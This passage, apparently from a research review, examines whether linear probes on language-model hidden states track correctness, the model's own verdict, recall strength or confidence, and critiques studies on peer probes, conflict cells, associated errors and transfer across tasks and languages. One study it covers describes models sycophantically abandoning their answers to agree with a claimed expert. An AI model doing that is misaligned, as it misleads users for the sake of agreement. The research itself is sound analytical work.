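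The ordinary AUROC hardly tests this ability. With 1,000 questions and four answers to each, a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one nearly always come from different questions.

This test doesn't work for probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question, such as those of Di Cicco and of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, because the model has the same hidden state at that point every time it answers the same question. The probe must read the hidden state after the model has begun to answer.

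Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran the test on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each question, the model is given a few facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and only for answers in which the model had not yet stated a conclusion. On a first set of 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens.

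That gap is less impressive once the comparison includes difficulty, because the number of proof steps a question needs and the length of the prompt together had an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore prepared a second set of 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. This time, the outside features (token probabilities and six facts about each question) reached 0.681, the hidden states reached 0.683, and the two combined reached 0.734. Adding the hidden states to the outside features is more informative than comparing their separate scores, because two equally good predictors can contain different information. Here, adding them improved the AUROC by 0.053, but this estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero.

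A technical error can also spoil the combined comparison. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few outside features, which ended up with about 0.01% of the weight. This made the "combined" probe effectively the same as the hidden-state probe. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the outside features afterwards.

In 73 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the hidden-state probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval, 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the outside features. So the probe was detecting more than the difficulty of the question.

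But the probe was detecting something that was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word counts in the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of pairs, and DeBERTa, a fine-tuned text model, did so in 72%. Kirin also found that the wrong answer stated its conclusion first in 78% of pairs in the second set. The probe was right about 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest. It seems to respond to early signs that the model is rushing to a conclusion.

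The result hasn't carried over to other settings so far. On GSM8K, the probe picked the correct answer in 53% of 253 pairs. On a sister model of Ouro-RLTT, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include 50%.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out the possibility that an outside observer could predict the errors from the question alone, but the observer could still use differences in the answers' text. The comparison also discards real differences in difficulty between questions, which any confidence estimate should reflect.

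### Another language model as the observer

A peer language model is a stronger observer than a small text encoder because it encodes about as much world knowledge as the model under study. Its hidden states can reflect how obscure a name is or how many steps a problem needs, but they can't directly reflect what happened inside the other model.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on the MMLU exam. When shown the answers, Qwen judged both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam right and Llama gets 78.3%. They then withheld the answers to make this knowledge matter less. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They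 conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Since Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, an observer who always predicted "correct" would be right about 78% of the time. On accuracy alone, neither predictor shows any ability to distinguish the questions Llama gets right from those it gets wrong, so their tie is little evidence of whether Llama has private information. Fine-tuning also changes the predictor's hidden states and could erase a signal that a probe on the frozen model would find.

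Their second experiment gives stronger evidence about outside observers. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, giving it the model's name with each question and answer. It predicted correctness better than eight separate predictors trained on one model each, by an average of 2.2 points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC, with the same total amount of training. Other models' mistakes therefore help predict a given model's mistakes, which would be surprising if the predictions depended mostly on information available only to that model.

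Related experiments on behaviour other than correctness have conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own or each other's responses to altered prompts. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model predicted its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped an observer predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Both experiments concern what models say after training or prompting, so they don't settle what a probe could find in frozen hidden states.

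### Questions that only one model gets right

*Masked by Consensus* is the most direct comparison of self-probes and peer probes. Ashuach and colleagues tested three models of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three datasets of factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two of mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). They read the hidden state at the last token of each question, at every fifth layer, and trained linear probes to predict each model's correctness from its own hidden states, from those of the other two, and from those of a text-embedding model of similar size.

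Across all questions, self-probes had no general advantage. Llama's and Qwen's errors could be predicted about as well from another model's hidden states as from their own. On the factual datasets, Gemma's errors were slightly easier to predict from its own hidden states, but those hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors. The most likely explanation is that Gemma represents questions better in general.

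Ashuach and colleagues argue that a tie of this kind can hide a private signal. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Gemma's hidden states show whether Gemma is about to succeed, a probe can use that private signal in place of Llama's to predict Llama's errors well, because Llama usually succeeds on the same questions.

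They therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best peer probe, averaged over layers. It comes from a version of the experiment that adds a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the possible peers.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements |
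|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.005 | +0.016 |

On disagreements, the self-probe did better in all nine factual cases. Seven of these differences are statistically significant, and all nine were significant before the comparison included the larger model. Nonlinear probes gave the same pattern. On MATH, the self-probes did slightly worse on disagreements, by 0.004 to 0.011.

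Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. That figure is the share of the distance between the peer probe and a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

share = (self − peer) / (1 − peer)

For Gemma on TriviaQA disagreements, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. That distance is 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, so the peer probe's AUROC was about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53. Over all TriviaQA questions, the same calculation gives 0.73 and 0.75. The private signal, if it is one, barely separates right answers from wrong ones where the models disagree. At the best layer instead of the average one, the leads are between 0.030 and 0.081.

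The lead also depends on depth. On factual questions, it is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive at about layer 10 to 15, and grows towards the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory as it processes the question. On MATH, the lead stays around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the peer probes are ahead in most layers.

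They conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem is public and determined by the problem's structure. However, their probes read the end of the question, before the models write any of their working, which can run to 2,048 tokens. A model might have no private sign of success at that point and acquire one while working. The GSM1K disagreements are also few, between 142 and 216 for each pair of models.

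### Can the selection produce the lead?

Testing only on disagreements could favour the self-probe for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. For example, disagreements could be unusually hard questions near the limit of what the models know. Ashuach and colleagues argue that greater difficulty should lower the scores of self-probes and peer probes equally, whereas the peer probes' scores fell further. They didn't train on disagreements alone because one model would then be right exactly when the other was wrong, so a peer probe could detect whether the peer was right and predict the opposite for the other model.

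The same relation causes a problem in the test set, though. In an extreme invented case, models A and B each get half of the questions right and agree on 80% of all the questions. A's hidden states contain no information about whether A is right, while B's show perfectly whether B is right.

| Probe predicting A's correctness | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Self-probe (reads A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
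| Peer probe (reads B) | 0.8 | 0 |

The peer probe learns that A is usually right when B is. This rule works well overall, but it is wrong on every disagreement. The self-probe therefore scores 0.5 higher on the disagreements, even though A's hidden states contain no private signal. Selecting only the disagreements creates this entire lead, and it would exaggerate a private signal in the same way if A had one.

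The reply from Ashuach and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because peer probes would fall further than self-probes here too. The growth with depth doesn't help to decide either, because the peer's own signal would also grow towards the later layers, and the penalty would grow with it.

The real peer probes score far above an AUROC of 0. At the best layer for Gemma on TriviaQA, the same arithmetic gives about 0.48 for the peer probe and about 0.56 for the self-probe. If the penalty explained the whole lead, the self-probe would score 0.5. Its higher score suggests that Gemma's hidden states help distinguish the questions only Gemma can answer from those only its peer can, but the true advantage may be smaller than the published lead. Even a lead produced entirely by the penalty would require the peer to have a private signal, so the consistent results on factual questions are hard to explain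 unless at least some of these models have one.

A balanced version of the experiment would avoid the penalty. Researchers could give equal weight, in training and in testing, to the four possible outcomes for a pair of models (both right, both wrong, only A right and only B right). B's success would then carry no information about A's, so relying on it would not help the peer probe. Researchers could also use a text-embedding model as the observer on the disagreements. It doesn't answer questions, so it has no successes or failures of its own that could mislead a probe.

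The penalty also doesn't affect Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models, because it used no peer probe. But differences in which subjects each model knows best could explain part of the small gap they found, and an outsider can learn those differences from the labels.

### Private information and confidence

A model may represent its own confidence even if a peer probe predicts its errors as well as a self-probe does. Two students who learned from the same textbook may be unsure about the same exam questions, so a teacher could predict one student's mistakes from the other's doubts, even though each student has their own. Similarly, language models train on much of the same text, so they could each compute an estimate of their own reliability and get nearly the same result.

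A self-probe can outperform an outside observer even if the model has no representation of its own confidence. Suppose a model's tokenizer splits an unusual surname into fragments that the model has rarely encountered together, and the model confuses the person with someone else. The fragments produce a pattern in this model's hidden states and in no other model's. A self-probe can learn from the labels that this pattern often precedes an error, even though the model hasn't estimated whether its answer will be right. A failed attempt to recall a fact could produce a similar pattern, and this fits the factual results of Ashuach and colleagues at least as well as a confidence estimate does.

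Whether information is private and whether it is an estimate of confidence are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations are possible.

| | A peer probe does as well | The self-probe does better |
|---|---|---|
| The model estimates its own reliability | Models with similar training arrive at similar estimates | The estimate reflects gaps that only this model has |
| The model makes no such estimate | Both models represent how well known a name is | A failed recall or an odd tokenisation leaves a trace |

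Comparison with an outside observer can still refute particular claims. If a peer probe predicts an error as well as the self-probe does, the self-probe's low score is no evidence that this model had detected a problem with its own answer, because another model could have predicted the error from the question itself.

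## Does the probe track correctness, recall or the model's own verdict?

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, while a model's confidence in it depends on the evidence the model has. A model trained on many pages that wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia can be confident in that answer, and a model with only weak evidence for an actor's name can give the right name with low confidence. Researchers train confidence probes on correctness labels and then treat the scores as a measure of confidence, so it matters which of the two a probe tracks.

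Ordinary test results can't show whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's own verdict, because the two usually agree. Suppose a model judges 1,000 of its own answers and its verdict matches the answer key on 850. A probe that reads only the verdict would then predict correctness with 85% accuracy, and training on correctness labels would reinforce this. Only the 150 answers where the verdict and the answer key disagree can show which one the probe tracks.

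### When the model and the answer key disagree

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such disagreements from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the others asked which actor played a certain character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each. As its self-judgement of each answer, the model then replied Yes or No to "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to either Yes or No for each answer.

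Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four cells. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on the film questions:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A: 927 | B: 1,853 |
| Answer is wrong | C: 293 | D: 2,487 |

The verdict matches the answer key for 61% of these answers. Across all models and both kinds of question, the match rate ranges from 55% to 76%, while guessing would give 50%. Models evidently have difficulty judging their own answers to questions where those answers vary.

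Lu saved the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the request for a verdict. Writing μ_A for the average hidden state in cell A, and so on, the directions are:

mixed = μ_A − μ_D

self-judgement = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction is the difference between correct and wrong answers, computed separately for endorsed and rejected answers and averaged in the same way. Their sum is the mixed direction, which is the difference between endorsed correct answers and rejected wrong ones, the only answers on which the model and the answer key agree.

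The test uses the two cells in which correctness and the model's verdict disagree: correct answers that the model rejects (B) and wrong answers that it endorses (C). A direction that follows correctness should score B higher than C, and a direction that follows the verdict should do the reverse.

Lu also fitted a direction on correctness labels alone, using the same difference of averages as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, so it is the closest of Lu's directions to an ordinary confidence probe. The table shows the results of fitting each direction on one kind of question and testing it on the other, averaged over the middle and later layers.

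| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Labels alone: AUROC for ranking C above B | Self-judgement direction: AUROC for ranking C above B | Correctness direction: AUROC for ranking B above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
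| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the direction fitted on correctness labels alone scored below 0.5, so more often than not it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The self-judgement direction transferred to the other kind of question every time.

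Lu found the same result on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without fitting anything on either dataset. The self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 in all 16 tests (0.544 to 0.823), while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all 16 (0.206 to 0.487).

### How correctness labels can lead to the verdict

A direction can follow the model's verdicts even if they played no part in fitting it. One reason is that the model endorses correct answers more often than wrong ones. Llama endorsed 33% of its correct answers about films and 11% of its wrong ones. If correctness and endorsement each add their own vector to the hidden state, subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones picks up about 23% of the self-judgement direction. That share can outweigh the correctness vector if endorsement changes the hidden state much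 more than correctness does.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the correctness direction gives equal weight to endorsed and rejected answers and still ranks the conflict cases the wrong way round. Lu's model of the hidden state helps to explain why. Let c be the vector that a correct answer adds and a wrong one subtracts, and let s be the same for an endorsed and a rejected answer. The correctness direction is then 2c, and the average hidden states of the two conflict cells differ by 2c − 2s. Along the correctness direction, the average score for correct but rejected answers minus the average for wrong but endorsed ones is

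4(c·c − c·s)

This is negative when c·s is greater than c·c, that is, when s points partly the same way as c and is large enough. The difference between correct and wrong answers then looks like a weaker version of the difference between endorsed and rejected ones.

A single graded quantity in the hidden state would have this effect. In an invented example, it averages 2 for correct answers that the model endorses, 1 for wrong answers that it endorses, −0.5 for correct answers that it rejects and −1.5 for wrong answers that it rejects. The self-judgement direction has length 2.5 and the correctness direction has length 1. Both point the same way, so both rank wrong answers that the model endorses above correct answers that it rejects.

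If this were exactly right, the last two columns of Lu's table would add up to 1 in every row. They add up to between 0.99 and 1.05 in six of the eight rows, and to 1.10 and 1.22 in the two OLMo rows. So for three of the four models, the separately fitted directions follow the verdict about equally well. This isn't proof, because two directions can have the same AUROC and still rank individual answers differently.

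Lu's result is some of the best evidence that a correctness probe reads something from the model itself. The labels came entirely from the answer key, yet the fitted direction predicted what the model would then say about its answer, even when the model was mistaken. Question difficulty can't have determined the direction, because every question supplied one correct and one wrong answer.

It is still unclear whether the direction detects a judgement or the cues behind it. Lu points out that the model's verdict may depend on familiarity, fluency or a general tendency to say Yes. If a famous actor's name makes the model more likely to endorse an answer, a direction that detects fame will predict the verdict even if the network has not computed any confidence at that point. The pattern remained in all eight tests after Lu adjusted the scores for answer length and for the average probability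 the model had assigned to the answer's tokens. Lu did not adjust for how well known the actor was.

The conflict test also understates how sensitive the directions are to correctness, because it shows only which influence is stronger. Lu ran a second analysis that used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. In all eight transfers, correct answers scored higher along the correctness direction than wrong answers with the same verdict. The verdict had a larger effect, with coefficients of 0.347 to 0.685, compared with 0.098 to 0.226 for correctness.

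The one exception was Llama on mathematics. When Lu fitted and tested the model's directions there, the correctness direction ranked the conflict cases with an AUROC of 0.693, slightly ahead of the self-judgement direction's 0.652. Llama's hidden states therefore hold some information about mathematical correctness that its verdict doesn't reflect. On films, the same model's correctness direction fell to 0.222.

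The cases are highly selected. For OLMo, only 362 of 5,549 mathematics questions had both a correct and a wrong answer with firm verdicts, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Lu tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Lu also used only linear directions, each a difference between averages, and a probe fitted by logistic regression might weight the same information differently. Lu didn't intervene on the hidden states, so it is unknown whether the model's verdict depends on these directions.

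### Errors that look like successful recall

A probe might also track how strongly the model recalls something. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They call the answer "Chicago" an associated error, because it comes from a strong connection the model has learned between Obama and Chicago. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the error is unassociated.

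To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Associated errors looked very much like correct answers inside the network. In the middle layers, about the same amount of information flowed from the name to the last token in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that part of this similarity follows from how they defined the categories. However, they found the same similarity when they disrupted the hidden states at the name or at the last token, and the definition doesn't involve those disruptions.

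They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from one type of error at a time. The table shows the probes' AUROCs for Llama, along with those of two predictors that don't use hidden states.

| Predictor | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
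| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probe that could tell whether an answer was true should detect both types of error. These probes worked well when the model had nothing to recall and much less well when it recalled the wrong thing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. "Mainly" is fair because the last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is better than guessing. The answer's probability did not help detect these errors.

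Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors overall but more common for popular subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most views, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. A probe tested mostly on obscure subjects will therefore seem better at detecting errors than it would be on the well-known people users often ask about.

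The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. It refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. This fits the probe results, though refusal training, unlike probing, changes the model.

### Surnames and birthplaces

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such associations. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability ρ. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random. They trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and kept some of the rest to test error-detection methods.

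Some of these methods worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance, including that of linear probes on hidden states, fell sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

They looked for a similar effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using real factual questions from SimpleQA. They couldn't control the associations here, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models stated higher confidence and answered more consistently across ten attempts. On the two open models where they could test probes, the probes and the other methods got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing when overlap was greatest.

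Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified learning problem, a method that generalises well must use such correlations, and so will be confident about some facts that were not in its training examples. A method that only memorised those examples would make unfamiliar cases easy to detect, but it would hardly generalise.

### Would real confidence miss these errors?

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a probe detects truth, but less clearly evidence against the idea that it reads the model's confidence. When ρ is 0.9, the surname gives the right attribute for at least 90% of people, including those the model has never encountered. A model that guesses from the surname therefore has good reason to be about 90% confident. The same confidence is reasonable for people whose surname gives the wrong attribute, since nothing marks them as exceptions. A probe that gave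 those wrong answers a score of 0.9 would be reading the model's confidence correctly.

The Chicago error is similar, except that the confidence is less reasonable. Many texts connect Obama with Chicago, but a careful reasoner would distinguish that connection from being born there. If the model doesn't make that distinction, its confidence is misplaced but real, and a probe that reads it should give the answer a high score, as with the firm misconceptions that Xi and colleagues found.

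So we would expect a probe to miss these errors if it reads confidence, but also if it has learned to combine signs of recall into a score. Page views don't contain the model's confidence, yet they have almost the same pattern as the probes, with an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors and 0.48 on associated ones. A probe that detected only how much the model knows about the subject would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

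Researchers could help to separate recall from the model's verdict by asking Lu's question about associated errors. Suppose that Llama gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago and then says No when asked whether that is correct. A probe should give the answer a low score if it follows the model's verdict and a high score if it follows recall. Cheang and colleagues didn't include methods that ask the model for its confidence, so their results don't show which would happen.

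*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) suggests that a probe's score can also change independently of the model's verdict. Tran fitted a linear probe on a model's first answers and kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation. The user then asked the model to answer again, changing its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers to 80 distinct TriviaQA questions, and the probe's score rose for 79 of those questions. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

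Tran concludes that the score tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. When the user simply asked again, the probability that the model assigned to its answer being true barely changed. If the probe read the same judgement that produces this probability, the score and the probability should have changed together. However, the probe was trained only on first answers, so part of the rise in the score may come from applying it later in the conversation. On new questions, the result held only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, and did not hold for four other models.

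### Does one direction work for every task?

A model with a single confidence variable should use it for trivia, mathematics and code, so a probe that finds the variable on one task should also rank answers on the others. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) tested this on 16 datasets in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*. They trained a linear probe on each dataset and applied it to all the others.

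Most probes predicted correctness on the dataset they were trained on but were close to chance on others. The main exceptions were within two groups of datasets, three sets of mathematical word problems and the sets of factual questions. Within each group, a probe trained on one dataset sometimes did as well on another as that dataset's own probe. The probes' directions were also nearly perpendicular. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

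The poor transfer supports this conclusion better than the angles do, but it was measured by accuracy, which depends on the probe's cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" as well as on its direction. A probe can rank answers well on a new dataset and still put nearly all of them on the same side of the cutoff, just as it can rank them well and be poorly calibrated. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so reporting it would have separated a poor direction from a poorly placed cutoff.

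The angle between two probes can be misleading because their weights include a good deal of noise. Two probes might share a component of length 1, while each also has an unrelated component of length 3 along dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. The cosine of the angle between them is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so they look almost perpendicular. But if the hidden states have a variance of 1 along the shared direction and only 0.01 along the others, the unrelated components barely affect the scores. Taking the variances into account raises the similarity to 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92.

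Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that this correction matters in practice. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish true statements from false ones, or honest answers from dishonest ones. The corrected cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

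The probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its first answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. If the model still believed its first answer, a probe that read its beliefs should have detected the mismatch. But the model's belief may have changed because an apparent expert disagreed, in which case there was no hidden belief to find.

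A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that the other probes failed to transfer only because they didn't find it. When they removed the most general directions from the hidden states, new probes could still predict truth within one kind of statement but were close to chance on the others. They conclude that there are both general and specific truth directions.

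The joint probe's success is weaker evidence about the network than this suggests, because the hidden state might mark true facts along one direction and true ethical statements along another, and the probe might have added the two itself. The same could be true of the probe that Yang and colleagues trained on trivia and mathematics together.

Lu's experiment suggests another possible reason for poor transfer. The self-judgement direction carried over between mathematics and films, two tasks that need very different knowledge, but the correctness direction didn't. If the network represents self-judgement more generally than correctness, a probe will transfer better to other datasets the more it relies on self-judgement rather than task-specific signs of error. Successful transfer would then be some evidence that a probe tracks the model's own judgement, but no evidence that it tracks correctness.

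### Other languages and other wordings

In *Shared Doubt* (2026), Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov trained a linear probe on answers to French questions and used it without retraining on five other languages. The questions had the same meaning in each language. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B, with the probe reading the hidden states at the end of the answer. The columns for a probe trained on the test language are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

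| Test language | MKQA, French probe | MKQA, own-language probe | Global-MMLU, French probe | Global-MMLU, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

MKQA consists of factual questions, and Global-MMLU is a translated exam from which the researchers removed the answer options. On MKQA, the probe trained on French did as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained on those languages, but much worse in Japanese. Across all language pairs, ranking was generally worse for less closely related languages. Calibration depended more on how similar the model's accuracy was in the two languages.

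Kyriakou and colleagues found that the probe relied most on the middle layers, where earlier studies had found that languages share much of their representation. They see the results as evidence of confidence features common to several languages.

The transfer rules out one version of case (c), in which the probe has memorised French words and phrases that often precede mistakes. It doesn't distinguish a confidence variable from other information that survives translation. The datasets contain the same questions in each language, so the topics and people stay the same. If the middle layers represent Marie Curie in much the same way in French and Russian, a probe that responds to her fame will work in both.

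Rewording statements within a language gives a less favourable result. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states separated true statements from false ones less well after superficial changes to how the statements were presented. This happened with several probing methods, model families and datasets, even on material where the model usually answers correctly in the standard format. They conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true.

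If a probe is supposed to detect truth, giving true statements lower scores when they are worded unusually is a failure, since the wording doesn't make a fact less true. If the probe is supposed to measure confidence, lower scores would be appropriate when the new wording also makes the model less sure and its answers less reliable. But if the model still answers correctly and endorses its answers, the probe must have relied on something other than the model's confidence. Asking the model for its verdict on each reworded statement would show which of these applies.

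### Separate features for doubt and error

The directions in these studies use the whole hidden state, so they can mix several kinds of information. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at smaller parts in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Llama-3.1-8B, each layer had 32,768 possible features.

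They gave Llama and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the four options. The quarter of questions with the least spread counted as confident and the quarter with the most as uncertain, and they left out the rest. They then made two comparisons for every feature:

- An uncertainty feature is more active for uncertain correct answers than for confident correct ones.
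- An incorrectness feature is more active for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones.

In Llama, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the incorrectness test, and 102 passed both and so counted as "confounded". Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model.

They also removed features by setting them to zero. Removing a single uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points. Of the 137 incorrectness features they tested one at a time, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing 55 of the confounded features together increased accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and made the model's choices much less uncertain. They chose those 55 because removing each one alone reduced uncertainty without reducing accuracy, but they measured the combined effect on questions they hadn't used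 to choose the features.

The separation depends heavily on which questions they include. When they split the questions at the median instead of using only the top and bottom quarters, many features changed groups. The figures in the last column are calculated from the percentage changes they report for Llama.

| Features that pass | Outer quarters | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Only the uncertainty test | 700 | about 320 |
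| Only the incorrectness test | 255 | about 90 |
| Both tests | 102 | about 470 |

Only 7.5% of the original incorrectness features kept their classification, and most of the others became confounded. A feature counts as purely about incorrectness if it fails a significance test for uncertainty, but a feature weakly related to uncertainty can also fail if the test uses too few questions. Patel and colleagues reply that their experiment used the features with the clearest separation, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain those features' lack of effect. That defends the claim that those features do little, but not the claim that the model generally represents error and uncertainty separately.

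The confounded features are useful to a correctness probe. Three of them, from one middle layer of Llama, predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. Answering only the 53% of questions with the best scores raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. All three features also become more active when the model is uncertain about a correct answer, so a probe that relies on them will give those answers lower scores, as it does wrong ones.

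## What would it take for a model to represent its own uncertainty?

Hidden states contain information that predicts a model's errors. Whether this means the model represents its own uncertainty depends on the meaning of "represent", which researchers use in different ways. In machine learning, people often apply the word to any hidden state. *What are we talking about?*, a paper on how scientists use the word, describes meanings that range from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a true model of the world. If a correlation is enough, every successful confidence probe shows that the model represents its uncertainty. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter conditions, because they use representations to explain what a system does.

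### Spread, reliability and self-estimation

A language model can spread probability over several answers without being likely to make a mistake. Asked to name a prime number below 10, a model might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 25% each, and it would be right every time. A model with a firm misconception might give 95% to Sydney as the capital of Australia and be wrong. The output distribution describes which words are likely to come next, not how likely the answer is to be correct. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that random variation alone is not evidence that a brain represents probability.

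A model might also have a state that varies with its reliability, such as the familiarity of a name. That is not enough for the state to function as an estimate of the model's own chance of being right. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, drew this distinction for people. They tested whether confidence in a visual judgement reflects something simple, such as the strength of the signal, or the probability that the judgement is correct given the signal.

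In an invented example, a signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an observer receives it with random noise added. The observer gets a reading of 2 and judges the signal to be +1. The probability that this is correct is 0.98 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.73 if the standard deviation is 2. The reading is the same in both cases, so the observer must take the noise into account to estimate the probability.

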